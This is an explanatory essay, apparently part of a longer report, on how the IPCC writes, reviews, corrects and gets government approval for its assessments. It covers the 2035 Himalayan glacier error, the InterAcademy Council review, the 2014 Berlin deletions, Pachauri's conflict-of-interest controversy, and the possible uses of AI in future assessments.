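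Dropping the rule might not relieve the authors' frustration, understandable as it is. Governments have approved the IPCC's findings six times and acted on them slowly. If authors added recommendations to the Summary for Policymakers, the same governments would have to approve them sentence by sentence, and those with the most to lose would have good reason to weaken or remove them.

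## Writing, reviewing and correcting an IPCC report

Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence, but they accept the underlying chapters as a whole, and the chapter authors are responsible for the content. The accuracy of those thousands of pages depends mostly on who writes them and on whether anyone makes the writers take their reviewers seriously. Nobody did this for a paragraph about Himalayan glaciers in the 2007 report, and it was published with a mistake. After the mistake came to light, the IPCC spent about two years revising its procedures.

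### From outline to finished chapter

The IPCC (2013) sets out the procedure in an appendix to its governing principles. Work begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists, officials and other likely users of the report draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate participants. The working group's Bureau, made up of its elected scientific leaders, chooses from the nominees. It must give governments a list of the participants and explain how it applied the selection criteria. Governments decide whether to commission the report and settle its outline, timetable and budget.

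Agreeing the outline with governments protects the IPCC from producing a report that nobody will use. Livingston adds in *Reports* that people expect governments to accept a finished report more readily if they have agreed its outline. But the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) found that an outline fixed years ahead leaves little room for new research. Governments also asked for subjects on which journals had published little, such as the costs of adapting to climate change.

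Governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the working group's Bureau chooses among them. It can also pick people nobody nominated, on the strength of their publications. Coordinating lead authors take charge of a chapter, lead authors write it, and contributing authors supply text or data when asked. Each team should include a range of scientific views, some newcomers to the IPCC, and normally at least two people from developing countries. The Bureau reports to governments on how far it met these aims. The rules make it harder for a small circle of colleagues to control a chapter, as critics suspected CRU's scientists of doing. They do less to prevent poor nominations. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council's panel that their governments did not always nominate the best people, sometimes for political reasons and sometimes because officials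 did not know who the best people were.

The authors write a first draft from the published research. Where competing views each have serious support, they must describe those views and the arguments for them. Experts then review the draft, normally for eight weeks. Since the fourth assessment (2007), any expert has been able to sign up as a reviewer through the IPCC's websites. Governments receive this draft for information only, so scientists can look for mistakes before officials comment.

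The second draft and a draft of the summary go to experts and governments at the same time, for at least eight weeks of review. Each government sends one combined set of comments, so the authors don't have to reconcile comments from different ministries.

Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material. They attend the meetings where authors go through the comments, and must ensure that the authors properly consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. If a significant scientific disagreement remains, they make sure an annex describes it. They also submit a written report to governments. But the lead authors keep the final say over the text.

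The working group's Bureau, which oversees the writing, also chooses the Review Editors, and one of these editors is normally a Bureau member. The InterAcademy Council concluded that the review was therefore not truly independent, and suggested that a separate group could appoint the editors. The 2013 rules left the choice with the Bureau.

Drafts are confidential until governments have accepted the report. The IPCC then publishes them, along with the reviewers' comments and the authors' reply to each one. Outsiders later used that record to work out how the glacier error had got through review.

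### The Himalayan glaciers

The chapter on Asia in Working Group II's 2007 report stated that if glaciers in the Himalayas kept shrinking at the present rate, the likelihood of their "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner is very high". The next sentence contradicted this, saying that the glaciers' area would probably shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF that no journal had peer-reviewed. The IPCC allowed such sources only if the chapter's authors had checked their quality.

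The InterAcademy Council went through the reviewers' comments. Six experts had reviewed the first draft of the section, and none had criticised it. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben-Gurion University wrote, "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The authors left the text unchanged and noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University doubted that the claim was true of the very large glaciers in the Karakoram, at the western end of the range, and cited research suggesting that they were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to obtain the references and would consider them for the final version. One of the papers had been published in 2005 and another was in press.

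An IPCC staff member pointed out that the section had only one reference. The Indian government, commenting on the draft summary, called the claim "a very drastic conclusion" that needed a supporting reference or should be removed. The authors answered that they had cut the regional material in the summary to a few lines, but the claim stayed in the chapter.

Shapiro's panel blamed the authors for not considering good comments and the Review Editors for not making them do so. The number of comments helps to explain both failures. The Asia chapter drew 882 comments on its first draft, then 526 from experts and 145 from governments on its second. Two of those 526 directly concerned the claim. An author hurrying through the list could easily have taken Saltz's comment for a point of wording and Fowler's for a request to cite more papers. No reviewer whose comment the panel listed called the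 date itself impossible, which would have been harder to overlook. Still, the authors had replied "will consider in the final version", and a Review Editor should have checked whether they did.

The IPCC then made things worse by responding slowly. It issued an official statement on 20 January 2010, more than a month after the error had become widely known and two months after the CRU emails appeared. The statement backed away from the date but did not say whether the IPCC had made an error or would issue a correction, and for a time the chapter itself went uncorrected. The IPCC's leaders explained that the main communications post had been vacant and that the Secretariat, the IPCC's small permanent office, had lost touch with the working groups behind the 2007 report, which had disbanded once their work was done.

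In 2010 the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency, a government body, checked Working Group II's report and its summary. It found that the report's main conclusions still stood, but that the summary emphasized harm more than the chapters did. Governments had agreed to this emphasis. A summary can reasonably concentrate on dangers, because ministers most need to prepare for them, but a minister who does not know about the selection will think the research is bleaker than it is. The agency also questioned claims, including one about African harvests, that rested on only a few unpublished studies.

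### Correcting a published report

In May 2010, the IPCC's Bureau began discussing a procedure for correcting errors. The IPCC (2010) proposed one to governments that October, and they adopted the final version in May 2011.

Someone who suspects an error writes to the Secretariat, which logs the claim and passes it to the current heads of the relevant working group. They and their Bureau decide whether to act on it. If the chapter's coordinating authors agree that they made a mistake, they normally draft a correction for the Bureau to approve. If they disagree, a small group that includes two Bureau members examines the text. If that group finds an error but cannot persuade the authors, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. The group and the expert panel each have two months to form and two more to report, so a fully contested claim can take eight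 months or longer. That is slow when newspapers are already reporting the error, though still faster than waiting for the next report.

The procedure covers only errors of fact that the authors could have avoided at the time. Nobody can use it to add research published after the report's cut-off date (IPCC, 2024), and it excludes differences of opinion. The 2035 date would qualify, because the chapter contradicted itself and contrary evidence was already in print. McKitrick's complaint about Jones's chapter probably would not, since the IPCC could treat it as a disagreement over interpretation.

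### The IAC review

UNEP signed a $950,000 contract for the IAC review, and seven governments and the WMO also contributed money. Twelve experts from several countries and disciplines had about four months to finish it, so that governments could discuss the report at their October meeting. They heard IPCC leaders and critics in sessions that the public could watch online. One critic was John Christy, an American climate scientist and long-standing sceptic. The panel also posted a questionnaire that anyone could answer, and more than 400 people contributed in writing or in person.

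The panel was therefore more open to critics than the Oxburgh panel or the Russell Review had been. Awkwardly, the twelve outside experts who reviewed its draft included Sir Brian Hoskins, who had been a Review Editor for Jones's chapter and so had done one of the jobs the panel was examining. The panel did not check whether the IPCC had described climate science correctly, so its report is evidence only about the IPCC's procedures.

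The panel judged the IPCC's process successful overall but overloaded. The number of relevant publications had grown from about 5,000 in 1991–1995 to 19,000 in 2001–2005. Between the first and fourth assessments, the number of authors tripled and the reports became four times as long. Drafts of the 2007 report attracted 90,000 comments, a few thousand for each chapter, and authors had to record a response to every one, including those about punctuation. The panel wanted Review Editors to pick out the most important issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer these in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments, and not have to reply in writing to editorial suggestions.

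The panel also found that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors, and few of the people who wrote to the panel knew why some candidates were chosen over others. Even if the choices were good, the IPCC could not easily show this to someone who suspected bias.

The panel did not want to ban grey literature, meaning reports and other sources not peer reviewed by a journal. In the third assessment, journal articles made up 84% of Working Group I's references but only 59% of Working Group II's and 36% of Working Group III's. Much of the information on farming practices or the cost of power stations is in reports by governments, companies and international agencies. The rules at the time required authors to check such sources and label them in the reference list, but the panel found few labels in the 2007 report.

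### Calibrated language

IPCC authors use calibrated language, a set of fixed terms for degrees of certainty, so that "likely" means the same thing in every chapter. These were the probability bands in the 2007 report:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | above 99% |
| Extremely likely | above 95% |
| Very likely | above 90% |
| Likely | above 66% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |
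| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | below 33% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Extremely unlikely | below 5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |

Authors could also rate the amount of evidence behind a finding (limited, medium or much) and how far experts agreed on it (low, medium or high). A third scale expressed the authors' confidence that they were right. "High confidence" meant about eight chances in ten, and "very high confidence" at least nine. Working Group I mainly used the probability bands, Working Group II mainly used the confidence scale, and Working Group III used only the ratings for evidence and agreement.

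One sentence in Working Group II's summary shows how badly this could go. The group wrote that by 2020, harvests from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50%", and gave the passage high confidence. A reader would take this to mean an 80% chance of something terrible. But very few studies supported the sentence, so its evidence should have been rated "limited". It was also too vague to be given a probability, because it named no countries and "up to 50%" could mean a fall of 2%. The InterAcademy Council noted that the words "up to" arguably made the statement certain to be true.

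The authors would have needed a claim that could turn out false to use the probability bands properly. To invent an example, they might have written that maize yields in a named country would *likely* be at least a fifth lower in the 2020s than in the 1990s. Anyone could later check that against the harvests, and a government would know that "likely" meant a chance above 66%.

The same part of the summary had other problems besides the African sentence. Many of its 71 conclusions gave no date and no amount of warming. Elsewhere the authors expressed very high confidence that nearly all European regions would suffer from "some future impacts of climate change", which is hard to dispute but not very useful. The panel thought that the apparent need for high-confidence statements had led authors to write vague ones. A similar preference for safe findings led Working Group I to leave out extreme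 projections of sea-level rise, although in this case it produced alarming sentences instead of cautious ones.

The panel wanted every working group to rate evidence and agreement, and to use probabilities only for well-defined outcomes supported by enough evidence. It also wanted authors to explain how they had reached each rating, and to print numerical probabilities beside the words used to describe them. Studies had found that readers who see only the words tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones, and that giving both works better.

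It also thought the confidence scale was redundant wherever authors gave a probability. For example, one could say that throwing two sixes is extremely unlikely without adding that one has very high confidence in this. The example works because the dice are fair and anyone can calculate the odds, one in 36. If nobody had examined the dice, one in 36 might still be the best estimate, but it would deserve much less confidence. Climate scientists are often in a similar position, which is a good reason to keep judgements of probability and confidence separate.

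IPCC experts met in July 2010, before the panel reported, to revise the guidance. According to the IPCC's *Comments on the Report on Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the new version distinguished a calculated likelihood from the authors' own confidence and required a traceable account of each judgement. It also stressed the need to tell readers about unlikely outcomes with very serious effects.

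### What the IPCC changed

Governments considered the panel's recommendations at a series of meetings from October 2010. The table leaves out those on communications and conflicts of interest.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for choosing scoping participants and authors | Adopted them, and required the Bureau to report on how it had applied them |
| Have Review Editors identify the main issues early, for authors to answer in detail | Encouraged this through guidance and training, but added no such step to the rules |
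| Encourage Review Editors to use their full authority | Issued new guidance, trained the editors and allowed up to four per chapter; authors kept the final say |
| Tighten the rules on grey literature and label it | Listed unacceptable sources but dropped the label |
| Rate evidence and agreement; reserve probabilities for well-defined outcomes | Revised the guidance in 2010, covering several of these points |
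| Have governments comment on the summary in writing before the approval meeting | Wrote this into the rules in 2011, though governments already did it |
| Create an Executive Committee with three independent members | Had a committee at work by September 2011; its leaders had proposed that outsiders should advise without voting |
| Elect an Executive Director to run the Secretariat | Kept a Secretary in charge |

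The IPCC made its largest changes to how it chooses people and its smallest to how it checks their work. Its leaders objected that an extra written summary would lengthen the schedule and add to the Review Editors' work. That is a fair concern about volunteers, but the existing rule already required volunteers to answer tens of thousands of comments in writing, whether or not they mattered. At its November 2011 meeting in Kampala, the IPCC decided that its revised guidance note for Review Editors adequately addressed the panel's advice (IPCC 2011).

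The new rules on grey literature exclude blogs, social media, broadcasts and private communications, and generally exclude newspapers and magazines. They would not exclude the WWF report, because authors may still cite reports by "international and other organizations" if they check the quality. The chapter team must now review every source before using it, and Review Editors help ensure that it does. But all sources go into one reference list, without the label for grey literature that the panel had wanted the IPCC to enforce. A reader who wants to know which claims rest on reports that were not peer-reviewed has to look up each source.

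At its meeting in Kampala, the IPCC also let each working group decide whether reviewers should be anonymous. The heads of all three groups wanted named reviews for the fifth assessment. Naming reviewers lets readers see who made each comment. Without names, it would be harder to tell that the warning about the Karakoram came from a scientist who had studied the region. But a junior researcher may hesitate to criticise a chapter if its lead author could later referee her papers.

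### The seventh assessment

These procedures now have to handle far more research. Livingston notes that Working Group I's report grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. The IPCC selected more than 700 authors for the sixth assessment as a whole, and they had tens of thousands of articles to assess.

The experts chosen in August 2025 to write the seventh assessment still do not know when their reports are due. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported that in October 2026 governments failed to agree a timetable for the sixth meeting in a row. Many want all three reports in time for the 2028 global stocktake, the periodic review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others want longer to review the drafts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). Both sides say they are trying to include more people from developing countries.

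*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained after the October meeting. The fastest would finish all three reports by September 2028, and the slowest by July 2029. Bomzan, who writes for the campaign group Third World Network, calls a schedule of less than three years unprecedented. Even the fastest timetable would deliver only Working Group I's report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, although the other two reports could still inform the political stage that follows.

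A short schedule puts the review at risk. The two formal review rounds must last at least 14 weeks in total unless governments waive the minimum, so most of the time saved would have to come from writing and revising. The InterAcademy Council's panel had already found that authors under a tight schedule did not always consider comments carefully. Governments that want the reports early could reduce this risk by asking for shorter ones.

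The IPCC is also trying to make its reports easier to check. Its data group has recommended that the seventh assessment archive the final data behind every figure, and that authors publish and cite their code (IPCC). Readers could then see where a series ends or where one kind of data replaces another. Nobody could tell this from Jones's graph for the World Meteorological Organization.

Artificial intelligence might help with the volume of work. *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence* points out that generative AI was not widely available during the first six assessments, and that the IPCC must now decide whether to use it to find and assess research and explain the results. The IPCC (2026) included AI in its background material for workshops this year, alongside systematic reviews, which search the literature by a fixed method that others can repeat.

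The case for using AI is strongest where people can easily check its work. A current model could sort thousands of comments by subject, fetch a paper that an author had been "unable to get hold of", and flag the contradiction in a draft that says glaciers will both vanish and cover 100,000 square kilometres. If it flagged an error that wasn't there, an author would lose a few minutes. Letting a model decide which of two conflicting studies deserves more weight is riskier, because a mistake would look just like an expert judgement. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* draws a related distinction between limitations of language models that people can address and those inherent in the technology.

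The existing rules already cover some uses of AI. Drafts are confidential, so an author who pasted one into a public chatbot might be breaking the rules. Lead authors remain responsible for their chapters, whatever tools they use, and must give every reviewer a considered answer. If a model drafts the replies to 90,000 comments, each reply will probably be polite and complete, which will make it harder for a Review Editor to tell whether any author has read the comment.

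## Agreeing the summary with governments

After the reviews, an IPCC report's authors take a draft Summary for Policymakers to a meeting of governments, where any delegate can object to any sentence. The outcome matters a great deal because most officials and journalists read only the summary.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC has three words for a government's endorsement. A fact sheet by the IPCC (2024) explains which text each one applies to:

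| Term | Text | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Summary for Policymakers | Discuss and agree every line |
| Adoption | The longer part of the Synthesis Report | Agree it section by section, about a page at a time |
| Acceptance | The chapters and Technical Summary | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through its wording |

Only approval gives governments control over individual sentences. A report's cover must state that governments accepted the chapters but did not approve them in detail.

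After governments approve the summary, authors may still alter the chapters to make them consistent with it. This is harmless if they are only adopting a clearer phrase from the meeting, but it would be serious if they changed a finding to suit a delegate. The IPCC therefore requires the lead authors to list every such change in writing.

### Inside the meeting

A session normally lasts about five days. Hughes describes one in *The Politics of Approval*. The working group's co-chairs sit on a podium with the people who wrote the section under discussion. Delegations sit below them in alphabetical order, with observer organisations at the back. Staff project the text on a screen, an author explains the evidence for a sentence, and delegates propose changes.

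Governments can ask to reword, move, add to or delete a sentence. They are supposed to argue from the report or the IPCC's rules, for example by claiming that a sentence is unclear, unbalanced or prescriptive. The authors then decide whether the new wording fits the chapter.

The rules only tell governments to consult the authors about consistency, but in practice the authors can refuse changes. Kari De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022, writes in De Pryck and Hulme's *Processes* (2022) that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can therefore keep out wording that contradicts the chapters, but they have no comparable way to stop governments from removing a true statement.

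If delegates cannot agree, the chair sends them to a contact group, a scheduled side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. For smaller disputes, the chair may call a "huddle" in a corner or corridor. Any agreed text goes back to the full meeting, which approves it if no one objects further. If delegates still disagree, the summary can record the disagreement in a footnote, or governments can agree to delete the passage.

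Delegates dislike being named in a footnote, which gives the others some leverage. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegate Mohammad Al-Sabban objected to text from a contact group that his delegation had not attended. When Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper, Al-Sabban told him that his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection when it was about to be the only country named in the footnote. Authors occasionally make threats too. The philosopher John Broome recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report before its authors threatened to resign. The two sides agreed the next day.

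Every government has the same formal rights, but few can use them fully. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended at least one Synthesis Report approval were represented by a single delegate. One person cannot sit in two contact groups at once or last through several all-night sessions. In the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions on the three working groups' summaries, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

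### Berlin, 2014

In April 2014 governments met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's summary on cutting emissions. The draft showed how emissions had grown from 1970 to 2010 in the World Bank's four income groups of countries: low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high. The Associated Press (2014) reported that some developing countries wanted only two groups, developed and developing, as in the UN climate talks.

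The way the summary grouped countries mattered because governments were also negotiating a new climate deal, which became the Paris Agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission limits only for developed countries. Using four income groups drew attention to upper-middle-income countries such as China, and so to the question of whether they should take on obligations as well, whereas using two groups kept attention on the older division between developed and developing countries.

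Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* gives the fullest account of the dispute. Raman works for Third World Network, a campaign group sympathetic to the objectors, who included China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and the Philippines. These countries said the income groups would harm them in the negotiations. They also criticised the method, because the authors had kept each country in one group for all forty years, even if its income had changed.

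This objection had some merit. Fixed groups are useful, since a group's emissions can't jump merely because a country has joined it. But if authors sort countries by recent income, those whose economies grew fastest end up in the higher groups, and a reader may wrongly assume they were that rich all along. A note under the graph could have explained this, but the objectors rejected a footnote proposed by Sweden and then rejected revised text from the Netherlands.

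Developed countries and the authors defended the graphs as sound science. According to Raman, some of those countries also called the data the "weapon" they needed for the negotiations.

After days in a contact group, governments deleted four figures and all the related text. The Netherlands and the scientists then tried to keep a reference to the material in the full report, but the objectors had that removed too. The income groups stayed in the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments could not edit. The IPCC (2014) lists thirteen countries that recorded reservations about the income groups, including India and Saudi Arabia but not China or Brazil.

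The section on international cooperation also shrank, from eight long paragraphs to ten sentences. Robert Stavins, the Harvard economist responsible for it, complained in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) that it had lost almost 75% of its text. In a follow-up, *Understanding the IPCC*, he wrote that governments had objected to passages they found inconsistent with their own positions, without questioning the passages' scientific validity. His complaint applied to developed countries as well as developing ones. The United States, for example, refused to let the summary call the UN climate treaty the "primary" forum on climate change.

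Smaller edits in Berlin had mixed effects. The draft had stated that cutting fossil fuel subsidies could reduce emissions "at negative social cost", meaning society would gain overall. After Saudi Arabia and others objected, the sentence referred to subsidies in "various sectors" and no longer mentioned the gain. Bolivia pressed for a warning about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and the final text stated that their availability and scale were uncertain. This was an improvement because the pathways relied heavily on those technologies.

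### The argument in *Science*

In July 2014 three groups of Working Group III authors published articles in *Science* about the dispute, and the journal also printed the deleted figures. Howard (2014) compared their views in *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*.

David Victor and two colleagues thought the income groups contained information that governments needed, because rising income was the factor most strongly correlated with rising emissions. Victor told Howard that governments with power over a summary would keep out whatever was politically inconvenient. He saw no way to fix this and suggested that people look to national assessments for controversial subjects.

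In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha considered the complaint that governments had overreached too simple. They argued that approving the summary gives governments a stake in the findings and distinguishes IPCC reports from many other technical reports. They wanted scientists and officials to talk more and start earlier.

Ottmar Edenhofer and Jan Minx, who ran the working group's support staff, thought changing the procedure would not solve the main problem of how to present findings that mix facts with values. In PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), Edenhofer denied that the Summary for Policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers, but warned that the IPCC would become less relevant if it could not get assessments of climate policy approved.

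The comments on the final draft contained plain warnings of the fight, though Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 comments on the drafts had hinted at it. One reviewer called broad groups such as "developed" and "developing" useless to policymakers. China complained that the draft highlighted emissions from 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term and per-person totals. Weeks before Berlin, governments had also struck similar income groups from Working Group II's summary.

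The co-chairs therefore had reason to expect trouble, and could have prepared graphs that showed emissions in several ways. That might have saved some of the content, though Victor was right that it would not have changed what the governments wanted. Losing the references was the worst part, because someone who read only the summary could not tell that anything was missing. A modest reform would be to let authors always cite the relevant chapter, even when governments reject their sentence, since this would not require any government to endorse anything.

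### The sixth assessment

The 2021 approval of Working Group I's summary, held online because of the pandemic, went better for the authors. Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in the statement that humans had warmed the climate system, and India argued that certainty differed between parts of the system. The authors agreed to name the atmosphere, ocean and land instead, and kept "unequivocally". Jessica O'Reilly's chapter on uncertainty in *Processes* describes how the Saudi delegation repeatedly questioned claims that lacked calibrated language or numbers. Germany disagreed, saying that statements of fact did not need a confidence rating.

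Approving Working Group III's summary in 2022 was harder. Hughes counted seven times that Saudi Arabia tried to insert "unabated" into sentences about reducing emissions or fossil fuels. Unabated fossil fuels are burned without capturing the carbon dioxide, so adding the word would still allow burning them with capture. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval.

Hughes suspects that some governments may have wanted a longer document because fewer people would read it. A more innocent explanation is that delegates often ask for clarifications and for findings that matter to their own countries. Mach, Freeman and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts in earlier assessments and found that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17% to 53% on average. Large deletions like those in Berlin are therefore unusual, though length is a poor measure of how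 informative a summary is.

Similar disputes arose over the 2023 Synthesis Report. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from a published record of the session that major emitters and fossil fuel producers, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, had weakened the report's message.

### What approval is worth

In return for this influence, governments consent to the findings. De Pryck argues in an essay for the *Green European Journal* that once governments agree on a finding in the IPCC, they struggle to challenge it in the UN climate talks. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits.

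Approving a summary commits governments less than the IPCC's leaders have sometimes suggested. In 2018 the United States accepted the consensus on the 1.5°C report's summary, then put on record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Two months later it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to let the climate talks "welcome" the report. A change of government can also undo that commitment. American delegates approved the 2021 statement on human influence, but four years later the Energy Department commissioned the Climate Working Group to question how serious the warming would be.

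Letting governments negotiate the summary's wording in exchange for their endorsement works best for findings about the physical climate. Authors can usually defend strong wording there, and a government's endorsement helps to end arguments about basic facts. It works worst for findings about who caused the emissions or which policies have worked, because governments have the most to lose from these findings and the easiest compromise is to leave them out. The AI Safety Report has no approval meeting, so it avoids this pressure but lacks the endorsement.

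### Does the IPCC understate the danger?

Some critics think this bargaining makes the IPCC too cautious, while others think the scientists are too cautious before any diplomat gets involved. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer argued the latter in *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* They pointed to effects of warming that had turned out worse than the IPCC projected, and suggested that scientific habits such as restraint and scepticism lead researchers to prefer the less alarming of two defensible estimates.

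Their best-known example is the 2007 report's omission of the more extreme projections of sea-level rise. The report gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s and disclosed that this left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would start flowing into the sea much faster. Pearce and Mahony explain in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that the methods behind the higher estimates were untested and the report's authors could not agree on them.

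Other evidence counts against a general bias. In 1990 the IPCC projected warming of about 0.3°C a decade if emissions continued unchecked. The actual rate since then has been closer to 0.2°C, partly because some emissions grew less than it had assumed. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf checked the sea-level projections from the IPCC's second assessment, in the mid-1990s. Those projections implied a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, and the seas rose by about 9. The mistakes about Himalayan glaciers and African harvests made the danger look greater than the evidence supported. Brysse and her colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC sometimes overpredicts, but they thought it underpredicts more often. Settling that would require a count of all the projections that events have since tested, not just the striking misses.

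The narrower claim, that authors tend to leave out dangers they do not know how to quantify, is better supported. Even the successful projection from the 1990s underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets to sea-level rise by more than 2 centimetres, though its estimates for other sources offset most of that error.

The 2007 sea-level range had a gap because scientists had left the ice results out of the projections before governments met to approve the summary. The material deleted in Berlin is still in the chapters, which shows that governments removed it from the summary. Anyone can check other cases by comparing the chapters and the final draft with the approved summary.

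The comparison does not capture the caution that scientists adopt with governments in mind. De Pryck reports that authors sometimes censor themselves before the approval meeting, after seeing a government's comments. O'Reilly thinks they have added more calibrated language partly because they expect delegates to demand it. Governments also influence the report's outline years earlier, and oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed even using the words "fossil fuel" in it.

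Governments do not always want a milder text. In the sixth assessment, Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the recorded interventions, often to support the authors or to stress urgency. Governments also approved the 2021 summary's statement that sea-level rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high. The authors gave this statement low confidence and explained that ice sheets were still poorly understood. The 2007 authors could have treated ice sheets in much the same way.

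### Where governments stand in late 2026

The United States is withdrawing from the UN climate treaty and the IPCC. American scientists can still take part if observer organisations nominate them, but they no longer have their government's support. They made up 14% of the authors who drafted the working groups' summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, the largest share of any country.

Without American delegates at the negotiations, the US government will not have agreed to any of the summaries, and can dismiss the seventh assessment as other countries' work. Their absence will not necessarily make the summaries weaker, since American delegates often tried to soften the text.

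The other major governments remain members. In 2025, China, India and Saudi Arabia were among those resisting a faster timetable for the seventh assessment, while European governments and many small island states supported one. Their next approval meeting should be for a special report on cities, due in 2027, and the United States will probably not send a delegation.

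## Speaking in public and declaring interests

Once governments have approved a summary, the IPCC's leaders have to explain it to journalists, who often ask what governments should do next. Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC from 2002 to 2015, often answered them. He was unpaid as chair and earned his living as head of The Energy and Resources Institute (TERI), a non-profit research organisation in India that also advised companies. By early 2010 critics were attacking him for his opinions and his outside work.

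### Pachauri's opinions and outside posts

In September 2008 Pachauri told the *Observer* that people should give up meat for one day a week to help the climate. In August 2009 the news agency AFP asked him about a campaign to bring carbon dioxide in the atmosphere down to 350 parts per million, well below its level at the time. He replied that as the IPCC's chair he could not take a position, but that "as a human being" he fully supported the goal. Although he had clearly separated the two roles, campaigners could now truthfully say that the IPCC's chair supported their goal.

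The attack on his outside work began in December 2009, a month after the CRU emails appeared. Christopher Booker and Richard North alleged in the *Sunday Telegraph* that he was making a fortune from his links with carbon trading companies, and that payments for his work with other organisations "must run into millions of dollars". TERI asked the accountants KPMG to examine his finances. *Climate Chief Cleared Over Payments* (Harvey, 2010) reported that companies including Toyota and Credit Suisse had paid for his advice, but that the money had gone to TERI.

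Monbiot (2010), in *The Smearing of an Innocent man*, gave the figures when the *Guardian* published KPMG's report that August. KPMG had examined Pachauri's accounts and tax returns, and TERI's accounts, from April 2008 to December 2009. TERI paid him a salary of £45,000 a year, and over the whole period he received at most about £2,200 from other sources, mainly book royalties, awards, articles and lectures. He had also given TERI a cash award that he was entitled to keep. The *Sunday Telegraph* apologised. According to NDTV (2010), it accepted that he had not made "millions of dollars" and said it had not meant to suggest that he was corrupt.

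The claim that Pachauri had enriched himself was almost certainly false. Monbiot was openly defending him, and TERI had commissioned the review of its own director, but the newspaper had a strong reason to contest KPMG's figures and did not. Whether he had a conflict of interest is less clear, because that depends on whether a reasonable person would worry about the payments, which an accountant can't establish. TERI gained from the fees, Pachauri ran TERI, and some of the companies paying the fees had a commercial stake in climate policy.

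The InterAcademy Council noted questions about Pachauri's work as an adviser to energy companies and member of their boards, but considered investigating them outside the panel's mandate. It found that the IPCC had no conflict-of-interest policy for its chair, its authors or the staff who supported the working groups. Only the Secretariat's professional staff had to follow such rules, because they worked for the WMO or UNEP. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, another large international review, also had no such policy for its authors.

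The panel was blunter about public statements. Many people who answered its questionnaire had complained about remarks by IPCC leaders that sounded like policy advocacy. The panel wrote that "straying into advocacy can only hurt IPCC's credibility," though it cited no study to support this. It added that audiences may mistake a representative's opinion for the IPCC's official position, however carefully the speaker words it. Pachauri's answer about 350 parts per million shows why this worried the panel.

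Pachauri answered questions on the day the panel reported, 30 August 2010. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on Review of Procedures* (2010), he said that he had disclosed his seat on the board of a company connected to the Indian government and had given "every penny" of his fees to non-profit organisations. A reporter asked about his remark that the 2007 report would shock governments into more serious action. He replied that he did not advocate any particular response, but that the size of the problem would shock any sensible person. This is a defensible reading of the IPCC's rule, since he had not told governments which policy to choose, but it would not reassure a government that opposed any serious action.

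The panel also recommended limiting the chair to one term, because it thought the two terms allowed by the rules, about twelve years, were too long in such a contested field. Pachauri was already in his second term and rejected calls to leave. He resigned in 2015 over allegations of sexual harassment, which were unrelated to the dispute about his finances (The Christian Science Monitor, *UN panel chair resigns amid sexual harassment claims*).

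He had also tried the opposite approach to publicity. On 5 July 2010 he wrote to the next assessment's authors, advising them to "keep a distance from the media" if anyone asked about their IPCC work. Ten days later he apologised in a second letter, explaining that he had only meant to stop new authors from speaking on the IPCC's behalf (IPCC, 2010). His advice was badly timed, because he seemed to be telling climate scientists to keep quiet in the same month that the Russell Review criticised CRU for its lack of openness.

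### Who may speak for the IPCC

Governments adopted a communications strategy in June 2012. In the version they amended four years later, the IPCC (2016) names the people who may speak for it and the subjects each may cover:

| Speaker | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chair and Vice-Chairs | The IPCC as a whole |
| Co-chairs of a working group | Their group's work |
| Secretary and senior communications manager | Procedures and the institution |
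| Authors and working group Vice-Chairs | Their own field or region, when a leader asks them to |

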